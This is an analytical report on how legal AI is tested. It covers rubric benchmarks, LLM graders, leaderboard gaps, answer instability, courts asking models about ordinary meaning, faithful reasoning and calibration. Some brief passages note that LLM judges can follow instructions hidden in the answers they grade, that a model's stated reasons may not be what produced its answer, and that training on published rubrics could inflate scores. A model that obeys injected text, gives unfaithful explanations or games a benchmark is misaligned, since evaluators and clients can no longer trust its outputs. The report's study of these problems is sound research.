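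A higher rubric score may not mean a better draft. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three levels of quality for 30 BigLaw Bench tasks and asked practising lawyers to judge them. When the lawyers compared documents in pairs, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they scored the documents with rubrics, the correlation was 0.150. Comparing pairs also took less than half the time. These results depend on whether the instructions given to the model produced the intended differences in quality, though an experienced lawyer had reviewed the method and found the differences realistic. The finding matters to both sides of the dispute, because an all-pass rate also depends on rubrics that may omit what lawyers value.

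Some tests now use intermediate measures. Artificial Analysis also publishes a near-pass rate, which shows how often a document misses no more than one or two criteria. Label Studio describes a two-round test. The first round is a pass-or-fail check of the facts, the law and the instructions. The second awards up to three stars for usefulness, including whether the draft reduces the lawyer's reviewing and editing. This comes closer to testing the objectors' claim, although timing lawyers as they finish real drafts would test it directly.

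The all-pass rate is more relevant when nobody will review the document before it takes effect. When a lawyer will review it, the near-pass rate, the type of omission and the length of the text are more informative. The reference answers that lawyers wrote for Legal Research Bench average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged about 2,320. A lawyer checking Sonnet's answers has to read more than four times as much, and neither the all-pass rate nor the weighted score penalizes the extra length.

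## Whether the test scores can be trusted

Every all-pass score depends on thousands of judgments about whether a document meets a criterion. A language model usually makes these judgments, because paying lawyers to grade every answer would cost too much. A grading error rate that hardly affects an average score can badly distort an all-pass rate, so the grader needs testing as much as the agents do.

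### How well a language model grades

GPT-5.4 grades answers to Legal Research Bench, Vals AI's set of 413 research questions. Before relying on GPT-5.4, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three candidate models grade the same 341 rubric items, which came from 45 answers to 15 questions. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87.4% of the items.

Raw agreement flatters a grader when most verdicts go the same way. The attorney majority passed 67.7% of the items and GPT-5.4 passed 66.3%. Two graders who gave random verdicts at those rates would still agree 55.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, removes that share:

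κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.874 − 0.558) / (1 − 0.558) = 0.715

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Kappa does not show whether a judge's errors are mostly too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on statutes, the judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers, which works out at a kappa of about 0.74. That is slightly better than GPT-5.4's kappa, but nearly all the errors were correct answers marked wrong. The judge scored the tested model, GPT-4o, at 62.1% accuracy, while the human raters scored it at 72.0%. GPT-5.4's errors were more balanced, with 7.0% of items wrongly failed and 5.6% wrongly passed. Drozdov and colleagues chose it partly for that reason over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had a marginally higher kappa but was stricter.

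The attorneys agreed with one another on 83.4% of the items, with a kappa of 0.644. This figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.4's, because GPT-5.4 was compared with the majority of three attorneys, which reduces the effect of one attorney's mistakes, while the attorneys were apparently compared with one another in pairs. (Drozdov and colleagues also describe the 83.4% as agreement with the majority.) If the figure is for pairs, all three attorneys agreed on about 75% of the items and split two to one on the rest. GPT-5.4's average agreement with a single attorney could then be anywhere from 79% to 87%. It grades about as well as a fourth attorney would, and possibly a little better or worse.

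*LexRubric* (2026) compared a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, with each of three legal experts and found lower agreement (79.36%, kappa 0.589).

Lawyers also grade inconsistently. Nagl cites an experiment from 1968 in which 17 American law professors marked the same set of essays with no guidance on scoring. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent grading, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. On a German mock exam that 15 or 16 people marked, the highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. Rubrics reduce such differences but do not eliminate them. Some of the apparent error of an LLM judge is therefore disagreement among the lawyers whose marks serve as the standard.

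Nagl also lists weaknesses of LLM judges that human graders mostly don't share. LLM judges can follow instructions hidden in the answer they are grading, and their verdicts vary between runs. They also tend to favour long answers, though human graders do that too. Another concern is that they may favour models from their own developer. Drozdov and colleagues report that each judge agreed with the attorneys least on answers from its own developer's models, and they take this as evidence against leniency. This is weak evidence, because a judge that was lenient towards those answers would also disagree with the attorneys. Artificial Analysis says it found minimal self-preference among the three judges it uses for Harvey's benchmark.

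### How grading errors add up

GPT-5.4 failed about 10% of the items that the attorneys had passed. If those errors were independent, a fully correct answer graded on nine criteria, the median in Legal Research Bench, would pass 0.9⁹ = 39% of the time, and an answer with one real omission would pass about 7% of the time.

The actual effect of these grading errors is smaller because they cluster on ambiguous items, and a further error makes no difference to an answer that has already failed. GPT-5.4's pass-or-fail verdict on whole answers matched the attorney majority in 39 of 45 cases (86.7%), close to the 87.9% agreement among attorneys. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be between 74% and 94%.

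Grading errors matter far more on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, whose tasks average about 60 criteria. A judge with an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing each criterion a document met would reject 45% of perfect documents. The validation of GPT-5.4 on short rubrics is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the scores on Harvey's test are.

Using several judges helps only if the scorer combines their verdicts correctly. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both apply the all-pass rule to each judge's verdicts separately and then average the results. If every judge wrongly rejects 45% of perfect documents, averaging leaves the error rate at 45%. Taking a majority vote of three judges on each criterion before applying the all-pass rule would cut that to about 2% if the judges erred independently. Their errors won't be fully independent, but pooling does seem to help. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark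 of German public law exams, cites a study in which a panel of three models came closer to expert marks than its best member did, by up to 0.15 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily.

### One benchmark on two leaderboards

Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both run Harvey's benchmark on 120 private tasks, but some models score very differently on the two leaderboards. The table uses Vals AI's figures from November 19 and Artificial Analysis's from December 3, 2026, at the highest effort setting shown for each model.

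| Model | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task | Vals AI score adjusted for hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.33% | 13.1% | 0.62 | 12.6% |
| Qwen4 Max | 21.25% | 9.4% | 0.36 | 14.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.33% | 9.4% | 0.74 | 8.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.25% | 15.0% | 0.06 | 15.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.00% | 7.2% | 0.75 | 2.4% |

Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a document with a material hallucination, which could explain some of the differences between its scores and Vals AI's, but not all of them. The last column is a rough check. If hallucinations were spread randomly across documents, Muse Wonder Full, which averages 0.62 per task, would produce e^(−0.62), or 54%, of its documents without any. Multiplying its Vals AI score by 54% gives 12.6%, close to its actual 13.1% at Artificial Analysis. The estimate is also close for GPT-6.2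 Astra and Grok 4.7, but it is more than five points too high for Qwen4 Max. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher at Artificial Analysis even though it had the most hallucinations of the five.

Other differences must therefore matter, and the good fit for three models may partly be luck. Vals AI uses GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges, while Artificial Analysis uses GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. The harnesses also differ. Vals AI runs Harvey's harness, including its tools for producing Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and adds several fixes. According to *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis built a separate harness with its own prompts and a plain code tool. At that time, it also required the exact filename specified in the task, so a good memo saved under the wrong name would fail.

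The models may also have used different amounts of computation on the two leaderboards. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $39.84 per task at Artificial Analysis and $19.37 at Vals AI, which might help explain its better result at Artificial Analysis. Vals AI warns that the two sets of scores are not comparable. To measure the effect of the hallucination rule, someone would have to grade the same documents with and without it. Testing the effect of the harness would require running the same model in both harnesses.

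The choice of leaderboard can change which model a law firm picks. Muse Wonder Full beats GPT-6.2 Astra by seven points on one and trails it by two on the other. Artificial Analysis's version is more relevant to a firm that worries about false statements because it checks for hallucinations, although its tools may be less like those the firm would use.

### What 120 tasks can distinguish

Gemini 4 Argon's leading score of 27.08% at Vals AI has a standard error of about four percentage points. On a new set of similar tasks, its pass rate could plausibly be from 19% to 35%. Muse Ember, in second place with 25.00%, trailed by five of the 240 verdicts (120 tasks with two judges each).

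Since all models attempt the same tasks, the fair way to compare two models is to count the tasks that only one of them passed. Drozdov and colleagues did this for models ranked next to each other in Legal Research Bench. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Opus 4.8 failed. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 17% of the time. Only two of the 12 neighbouring pairs differed by more than chance would easily explain, so the researchers advise reading the ranking as tiers.

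With 120 tasks, the tiers have to be wider. If two models disagree on about a fifth of the tasks, as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did, the gap between their scores must be roughly nine points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The top nine models on Vals AI's November leaderboard are all within nine points of one another. Scores for single practice areas are even less reliable. Artificial Analysis has five tasks per area, so one task moves an area's score by 20 points.

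The leader's score is also likely to be somewhat too high, because the model that comes first out of 44 has probably been lucky as well as good. In Legal Research Bench, each model answered every question only once, so the scores don't show how many of its passes a model could repeat.

Margins of error account for chance in the choice of tasks, but not for the possibility that a model has already seen them. In *There is no free benchmark* (2026), Guha, Zhang and colleagues describe earlier tests that became useless after their data appeared online and ended up in training sets. Vals AI has published only five of its 413 research questions. Harvey keeps its 120 test tasks private but has published 1,250 similar ones with their rubrics. Grupen and colleagues suggest that developers use the criteria in these rubrics as reward signals in training. Because the private tasks mirror the public set's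 mix of practice areas and tasks, a model trained on the public set could learn what Harvey's rubrics usually look for without memorising any private answers. Its score would rise, but it might not get better at work that other lawyers would grade differently.

### Who builds the tests and who reports the scores

According to Guha and colleagues, organisations with the money and access to test legal AI well tend to have a stake in the result, while independent researchers often lack both money and access. Many commercial products are open only to paying institutions. A vendor that runs its own test can choose tasks its product handles well and publish only the best result.

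Paxton AI, for example, advertised more than 94% accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to say whether one case explicitly overruled another, which is so easy that programs that only count words do it almost perfectly. After an academic test found that Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool hallucinated on 33% of questions, the company responded by disclosing an internal error rate of 10%. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, but nobody outside the company can check, because it did not explain how it built its own set. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* follows how vendors' promises about hallucinations have changed, and quotes the company Eve on an extra layer it calls "Trust but Verify".

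Harvey's benchmark gives every model a low score, so it does little to promote AI in general. But Grupen and colleagues concluded from their first results that no single model is enough and that the strongest systems will combine several. That may be right, but it also helps Harvey sell its product, which is built on several companies' models. Harvey also thanks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models the benchmark ranks, for contributing.

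Outside companies run the tests, so Harvey doesn't produce the scores on either leaderboard. This removes one conflict of interest, but the standard still isn't independent, because Harvey supplies the tasks and rubrics and helped design Artificial Analysis's hallucination check. The testers may also have commercial ties. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant in each of its 2025 studies of legal products was a customer.

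Those studies also let vendors withdraw before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from three tasks after Vals AI had written the first report, and Harvey and vLex each withdrew from one. According to LawNext, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part in the second study, and vLex withdrew before publication, saying the test was not designed for enterprise tools. Vendors have the most reason to withdraw when they expect a poor score, so the published results probably make legal AI products look somewhat better than they were.

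### Lawyers working alone

A pass rate of 27% is hard to interpret without knowing how often experienced lawyers pass the same tasks. The developers of the newer all-pass tests have not published that figure. The two Vals Legal AI Reports of 2025 did compare AI products with lawyers, but they gave partial credit and tested products that are now old.

For the first report, in February 2025, Vals AI collected more than 500 sample questions from law firms. Cognia Law, a legal services company, hired independent lawyers of average ability. They had two weeks to complete what they believed was ordinary client work. A language model graded the answers against lists of required points. The table compares the lawyers with the best product on each task.

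| Task | Lawyers | Best AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting clauses and data | 71.1% | Harvey, 75.1% |
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | Harvey, 94.8% |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | CoCounsel, 77.2% |
| Marking up contracts | 79.7% | Harvey, 65.0% |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | Harvey, 77.8% |
| Building chronologies | 80.2% | Harvey, 80.2% |
| Searching US company filings | 70.1% | Oliver, 55.2% |

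The four-point gap on extraction is within the margins of error. AI's leads on document questions, summaries and transcripts exceed those margins, though picking the best of several products slightly favours AI. The lawyers did better at revising contracts and at open-ended searches through company filings. For those searches, however, they could use Google and the regulator's search page, while Oliver may not have had access to every type of document.

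Vals AI's *VLAIR* report on legal research followed in October 2025. ChatGPT, three legal research products and lawyers from a US firm answered the same 200 questions. The lawyers could use any resources except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%. The lawyers scored 69% overall, and the AI products scored 74 to 78%.

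Vals AI also reports that AI outscored the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of nine points where they were ahead. These margins imply an overall AI lead of about 21 points, but the published totals show a lead of five to nine, so the two sets of figures can't both describe the average AI product. The 31-point margin may come from the best product on each question, so the totals are safer to rely on.

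The lawyers had fewer zero scores than the AI products but more often received only partial credit. Vals AI attributes this to the lawyers' short, direct answers, which left out some of the listed points. A client may prefer such an answer, and a partner might have asked for one. The study therefore shows that the AI products covered more of the expected content, but not that they gave better advice. The lawyers outscored the AI products on four of the ten question types, which Vals AI credits to their understanding of context and their judgment in combining sources.

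In a newer study by a vendor, Thomson Reuters (2026) had experienced attorneys compare answers from its product CoCounsel Legal with experts' reference answers on 50 of the company's test tasks. The attorneys preferred CoCounsel's answer on nearly 40% of the tasks, so the expert's answer was at least as good on the rest. CoCounsel took less than eight minutes per task, while the company estimated that a lawyer would need six hours on average. The company chose the tasks and published the result, but if the figures are right, an agent can sometimes produce a better first draft than an expert's reference answer.

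### Negotiation, client advice and open questions

Much of the work clients pay lawyers for has no answer that a tester can write down in advance. Blockchain News reports that Harvey has extended its benchmark to one such area, contract negotiation. In one task, the agent receives earlier versions of a services contract, internal memos and a negotiation playbook, and must respond to the other side's proposed changes. This tests whether the agent protects its client's position in a single written response. It can't show whether a concession in the first round will weaken the client in the third, or whether the agent can tell when the other side is bluffing.

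Researchers have also begun testing how models advise clients. *DLawBench* (2026) uses multi-turn consultations with clients who tell their stories in different styles. It grades both the legal analysis and the questions the model asks, which matters because real clients often leave out the decisive fact. Ten legal experts checked its panel of LLM judges on 422 rubric items, more than half of them about the questioning. A rubric that records whether the model asked when the landlord returned the deposit can't measure whether a frightened tenant would have trusted the model enough to answer.

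Questions with several defensible answers remain the largest gap. A fixed rubric can fail a sound answer that its author did not foresee, and high agreement between an LLM judge and lawyers who use the same rubric would not reveal the problem. *GPBam* tells its judges to credit legally sound departures from the model solution, but this does not show that they can recognise them. Researchers could test this by giving a judge pairs of answers that reach opposite conclusions and that experienced lawyers consider equally defensible, then counting how often it accepts both. Nagl's survey, which covers work up to October 2026, found no study that tested a grader on alternative solutions.

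## Whether answers are stable and the stated reasons are real

Legal Research Bench put each question to each model once, in one wording. A single answer doesn't show whether the California tenant whose landlord kept a $2,400 deposit would get the same advice tomorrow, or after telling the story in a different order. It also doesn't show whether the stated reasons are what produced the advice. To find out, researchers repeat a question, reword it or change one fact at a time, and compare the answers.

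### The same question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, started from 500 US federal appeals decisions in which one judge on the panel dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side, and changed the names so that other models would not recognise the case. The researchers then asked three leading models of the time which party should win, 20 times per question. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero.

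| Model | Gave both answers at least once | Agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% of questions | 52.9% of answers |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The companies don't publish enough to establish why the answers varied. One likely cause is rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the computers in a data centre don't always use the same order. A tiny difference may change one word early in the analysis, and the rest of the analysis builds on that word.

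In the middle column, a question counts as unstable if at least one of its 20 answers differed from the rest, and many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were close to that minimum. But 20 runs also miss some instability. If a model gives the other answer to a question 2% of the time, there is about a two-thirds chance that all 20 answers will be identical.

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently, for example on whether a limit on commercial speech went further than necessary. *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that lawyers also give different answers to the same question, so disagreement alone doesn't prove an error. But a client who asks once gets only one answer and doesn't learn that the opposite answer was about as likely.

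Instability is harder to excuse when a question has a settled answer. *The Lawyer That Never Thinks* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) gave six models questions from the US bar exam, twice in each of six sessions over 30 days. In one question, police ask a murder suspect's aunt where they could find firearms, and she fetches a pistol from the bedroom. GPT-4 first answered, correctly, that the indictment stands because a private citizen obtained the pistol. The second time, it said the indictment fails because the aunt acted as an agent of the police. Both answers came with a fluent explanation. The example is more useful than the paper's ranking of the models, because the paper describes GPT-4 as both one of the most consistent and notably variable.

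All of these models are obsolete, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability among models released up to mid-2026, but they tested tasks outside law. A law firm can repeat the test on its own system by sending it the same 50 questions 20 times each.

### Facts that should matter and facts that should not

A good test also checks that the answer changes when it should, since a model that convicted every defendant would be perfectly stable. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built from 8,000 short criminal cases under Chinese law. Some edits to the cases paraphrase or reorder the facts, change the defendant's gender or wealth, or add an irrelevant expert opinion, none of which changes the correct result. Others change a legally relevant fact, such as whether the defendant acted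 knowingly or in self-defence.

If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to case *x* and *x*′ is the edited case, the test measures two shares:

invariance = share of irrelevant edits for which *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*)

change alignment = share of relevant edits for which *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Change alignment gives credit for any change, even from one wrong offence to another, so Chen and colleagues also check whether the model picked the right statute. They report that existing legal models react to irrelevant edits and often fail to tell related statutes apart. This may harm the public most, because people without legal training often describe their problems vaguely or incompletely, as Hu and colleagues note, and are the least able to notice a wrong answer.

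Deciding which facts are irrelevant is itself a legal judgment. The test treats a defendant's unrelated past behaviour as irrelevant but a record of reoffending as relevant. Wealth is irrelevant to guilt for most crimes, but many courts consider it when they set a fine.

Paired cases are also the cleanest way to look for unequal treatment, because the two cases can be identical except for the defendant's gender, for example. Real sentences for men and women also reflect differences in what the defendants did. Chen and colleagues vary the defendant's gender, ethnicity, wealth, education and household registration (China's official record of where a person belongs), as well as traits of the victim and the defence lawyer. They cite earlier research in which models acting as judges were inconsistent and biased, with errors spread unevenly across such factors.

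Random instability can look like bias. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 cases with a man and then a woman as the defendant, and the verdict differs in 100 pairs. If the model also changes about 100 verdicts when it gets the same cases twice, the swap may have had no effect. The direction of the changes helps distinguish bias from chance. If 50 were harsher on the man and 50 on the woman, chance would explain them, but 80 against the man and 20 against the woman would be strong evidence of bias. Invariance is 90% either way, so reporting only that figure would hide the difference.

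### Models as evidence of ordinary meaning

Sensitivity to wording becomes a problem for courts when a judge asks a model what a word means. US judges usually give an undefined word in a contract or statute its ordinary meaning, which is how typical speakers would understand it. They have mostly relied on dictionaries and their own intuition to determine that meaning.

In May 2024 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap, and a child was injured on it. His insurance covered "landscaping", but he lost because he had stated in his insurance application that he did not build recreational equipment, so the ruling did not depend on the meaning of "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom agreed but wrote separately about that meaning, which dictionaries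 had failed to settle. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it can be, and Google's Bard gave a more equivocal answer.

Newsom argued mainly that models can predict how ordinary people use a term because they learn from hundreds of billions of words, in texts ranging from novels to comment threads. He also argued that they take context into account, cost little, and let a judge publish the exact question and answer, whereas judges rarely explain why they preferred one dictionary definition to another. He wanted models to be one aid among several. As an example of their limits, he noted that when asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT described a sled but left out the stocking cap that many Southerners call by that name. In *Deleon*, a later case about whether threatening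 someone with a gun "physically restrained" them, he again described models as a supplement to dictionaries.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this argument on 138 invented insurance disputes modelled on real policies. In one, an accident damages a GPS unit in Steve's car, and the policy covers "car accessories". They put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings. Some wordings asked whether Steve was covered, "yes or no" or "no or yes". Others asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, or to choose between two options, given in either order. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer to all nine wordings. GPT-4 gave the same answer to all nine in five of the 138 disputes.

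That result partly reflects trouble with grammar, because some of the wordings contain double negatives that people also find hard, such as whether one disagrees that Steve is not covered. A model may therefore give a different answer because it misread the sentence, not because it reached a different conclusion about accessories. Four of the nine wordings accounted for two-thirds of the minority answers, but even without those four, the models were unanimous in only a third of cases.

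A party could try several wordings and show the court only the one that helps its case. With GPT-4, changing the wording could produce either answer in 133 of the 138 disputes. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues made subtle edits to Newsom's two queries until the answers reversed. Newsom had anticipated this objection and replied that lawyers can also shop among dictionaries and that judges should disclose their queries. But disclosure doesn't reveal the wordings that a lawyer tried and discarded. It would be safer to fix a set of wordings in advance and report every answer.

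The models' answers also have to match people's judgments. About 30 people had judged each dispute in an earlier study. GPT-4 did best when asked a plain yes-or-no question. Its answers then matched the majority view 83% of the time, after the researchers had set the cut-off using the same human data. Always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time. In one dispute that GPT-4 got wrong, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from "an internal source". GPT-4's answer strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought the damage was covered.

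Defenders of the method reply that it only has to be better than the alternatives. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the law professors David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel argue that a tool can be useful without being perfectly accurate if it is harder to misuse than other methods. Eric Martínez compared GPT-4 with judges, lawyers and laypeople on terms from decided cases. GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78% of the terms, and Martínez concludes that models can track lay consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues object that judges should hesitate to use a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time without reliable warning. But if Martínez is right, the same objection applies to a judge's own intuition.

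Newer models have weakened the part of the critics' case that concerns stability. Most of the 15 models had little training beyond predicting text, because the researchers wanted to test Newsom's claim about training data. In a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, GPT-5 with reasoning switched on was relatively robust to changes in wording but still did not track human judgments well. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) calls the first problem the reliability gap and the second the epistemic gap. A model that gives the same answer every time closes the reliability gap, but its answer may still differ from what ordinary readers understand.

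One possible reason is that a model's account of a word may come from dictionaries and online discussions of its meaning, not from the way people use it. *Speaking of Language* (2026) lists as an open question how well a model's statements about language match the patterns it has implicitly learned.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) questions whether there is one correct ordinary meaning to find. The question matters little when nearly everyone agrees. Judge Joshua Deahl of the D.C. Court of Appeals, for instance, used a model to test whether it is common knowledge that leaving a dog in a parked car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat harms it. But if 17 out of 30 people think a policy covers the damage and 13 do not, the split is the useful finding, which a survey would show but a chatbot's "yes" would hide. Newsom dismissed surveys as impractical, yet researchers recruited about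 1,340 people online to judge all 138 insurance disputes.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A model writes its explanation by predicting text, as it writes everything else, so the explanation may not describe what led to the answer. For example, a client's angry email might influence the answer even though the memo cites only the statute. Many models also work through a problem in hidden text first, and the user sees at most a summary of it.

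An explanation is faithful if the factors it names are the ones that determined the answer. One test is to alter the facts. Suppose an agent says that a landlord must return a deposit because the itemised statement came 19 days late. The tester changes the statement's date to one before the deadline and runs the case again. If the answer stays the same, something other than the delay supported it. The tester then restores the original date and adds an irrelevant detail, such as the landlord owning 200 flats. If the answer now changes but the explanation still mentions only dates, the explanation has left out a factor that influenced the answer.

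The tester can also change the 21-day deadline to 60 days in the model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the model relies on that reasoning, it should now conclude that the landlord was on time. If it still concludes that the landlord was late, it either ignored the reasoning or corrected the mistake, and the tester has to read what the model wrote after the change to find out which.

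In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) examined whether better explanations come with more accurate answers. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to analyse each case and predict whether the Court had found a violation. The Court asks whether the state interfered with expression and, if so, whether the interference had a basis in law, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. Three law students rated the analyses of 22 cases against the Court's reasoning.

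When the prompt included an expert's description of these steps, the average thoroughness rating rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. Accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, a difference of one case. Always predicting a violation would also have scored 77%. Across 60 rated analyses, the correlation between thoroughness and a correct prediction was 0.08.

The sample is too small to show that the two are unrelated. Only five of the 22 cases went in the state's favour, and with 60 ratings the true correlation could easily be as high as 0.3. Still, these results give no reason to trust a prediction because the analysis behind it looks thorough.

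In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts sent to a prisoner, the model's result did not match its reasoning. According to its analysis, the facts strongly supported finding the interference unlawful, which would have been enough for a violation. But the model did not predict a violation on that ground and moved on to the remaining steps. The Court had accepted the legal basis because the parties did not dispute it, but the model had no access to that information.

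GPT-5.4 used an average of about 1,700 to 3,550 tokens (words or parts of words) of hidden reasoning per case, and roughly 960 to 1,340 in its visible analysis. OpenAI's summaries of the hidden reasoning were often empty. Raina and colleagues rated only the visible text and did not alter any facts, so their study does not directly measure faithfulness.

A developer can also design a system so that the answer depends on the stated reasons. Chen and colleagues' LexGuard has one agent argue for the prosecution and another for the defence, each linking its facts to passages in the case description. A solver then tests those facts against a formal version of the statute and determines the offence and the range of penalties. The conditions the solver checks do produce the result, although a language model still decides which passages amount to intent.

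### Confidence and abstention

A system that sometimes gets the law wrong is much safer if its stated confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. To measure this, testers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a system gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), and gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the weighted average, called the calibration error, is 9 points.

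Good calibration tells a system when to abstain and hand the question to a person. If an error costs *C* and a handover costs *A*, the system should answer only when its chance of being right, *p*, satisfies:

*p* > 1 − *A*/*C*

If a lawyer's review costs $150 and a wrong letter would cost the tenant the whole $2,400 deposit, skipping the review is worthwhile only when the letter is more than about 94% likely to be right. A system that claims 95% confidence but is right only 75% of the time would send the letter without review, at an expected cost of $600.

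Dahl and colleagues found that the general models they tested could not always predict when they would state legal falsehoods, and often answered questions with a false premise instead of correcting it. Those models are several generations old, but current ones still differ widely in how often they guess instead of declining to answer.

In the insurance experiment, GPT-4's probabilities were more extreme than public opinion. When it put nearly all its probability on "covered", a little over 80% of people agreed, according to the line that Purushothama and colleagues fitted to the data. When it put nearly all its probability on "not covered", about 30% of people still thought the policy applied. Purushothama and colleagues warn that such probabilities describe the next word and should not be read as confidence in the answer, so a court could not use them in place of a survey.

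Another approach is to ask the same question several times and treat agreement as a sign of confidence. In the tax experiment by Jurayj and colleagues, all 47 answers on which two methods agreed were correct. Agreement is a much weaker sign of correctness on contested questions. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of the 500 appeal questions, but its overall score means it matched the court on at most 59% of those 447, even if it did as badly as possible on the other 53.

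Blair-Stanek and Van Durme say that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did slightly better than chance overall, but they counted 20 answers to the same question as independent. With 500 questions, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so neither model did clearly better than chance. Saying that the point is unsettled would have been a better response to these questions than abstaining, because it tells a client more.

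### The same faults in judges and lawyers

Judges can be arbitrary too. Virginia's Supreme Court removed Judge James Shull from office for deciding a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. Each of the 500 appeals also divided judges who had heard the same arguments. But those appeals show disagreement between judges, while the 10 to 50% rates describe inconsistency within a single model. A comparable test of a human would need one judge to decide the same case twice with no memory of the first time, which no court can arrange.

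People can also reach a conclusion first and find reasons for it afterwards. Newsom admits in the Eleventh Circuit opinion, as few judges would in writing, that photographs of the trampoline affected his view of the case. Nothing in them looked like landscaping to him, though he could not explain why. Raina and colleagues compare a model's hidden reasoning to a court's private deliberations, which the public doesn't see either. Newsom also observes that lawyers "hallucinate too", sometimes on purpose, when they shade the facts or leave out authorities that hurt their side.

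Courts have ways of exposing some of these faults. Opposing lawyers answer each other, dissenting judges publish their views, and a higher court can reverse the decision. A person who asks a chatbot for advice usually gets one answer that nobody challenges. Models are far easier to test than judges, though. Before a model affects any real defendant, a court considering it can run the same case a thousand times, changing only the defendant's sex, which it cannot do with a judge. Such testing also matters more for a widely used model, because its bias could affect cases in every courtroom that uses it, rather than just one judge's cases.

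## AI systems that decide disputes

An AI system can predict how a judge will rule, draft a ruling for a judge to sign, or make the ruling itself, and some software does more than one of these. The American Arbitration Association, a US nonprofit, runs arbitrations, which are private proceedings that end in a binding award. Its AI Arbitrator drafts awards for a human arbitrator. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the same tool also powers a Resolution Simulator, which gives a company a non-binding analysis of its case before it files a claim. In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) describe their commercial product, Arbitrus, as a machine that "automates all dispute resolution". *Generative Misinterpretation* reports that a few scholars would let language models decide whole court cases and write the opinions, but argues that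 the models are not yet fit for judges' chambers.

### Predicting the Supreme Court

A forecast is right if it matches what the court does, even when the court makes a mistake, but a ruling must be correct or at least defensible in law.

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 forecast every case that the US Supreme Court heard in full in the term that began in October 2025. The models did surprisingly well at some parts of the task, but much of their accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's usual ideological alignment. A program that always expects the six justices appointed by Republican presidents to vote for one side and the other three to vote against it would get six votes right when all nine vote for that side, without reading the briefs. The four models also predicted too many ideological splits,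 especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow technical grounds.

A lawyer deciding whether to settle can use such a forecast regardless of why it is accurate, but a judge can't use it to decide a case, because "the conservative justices usually vote this way" is not a legal reason.

### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

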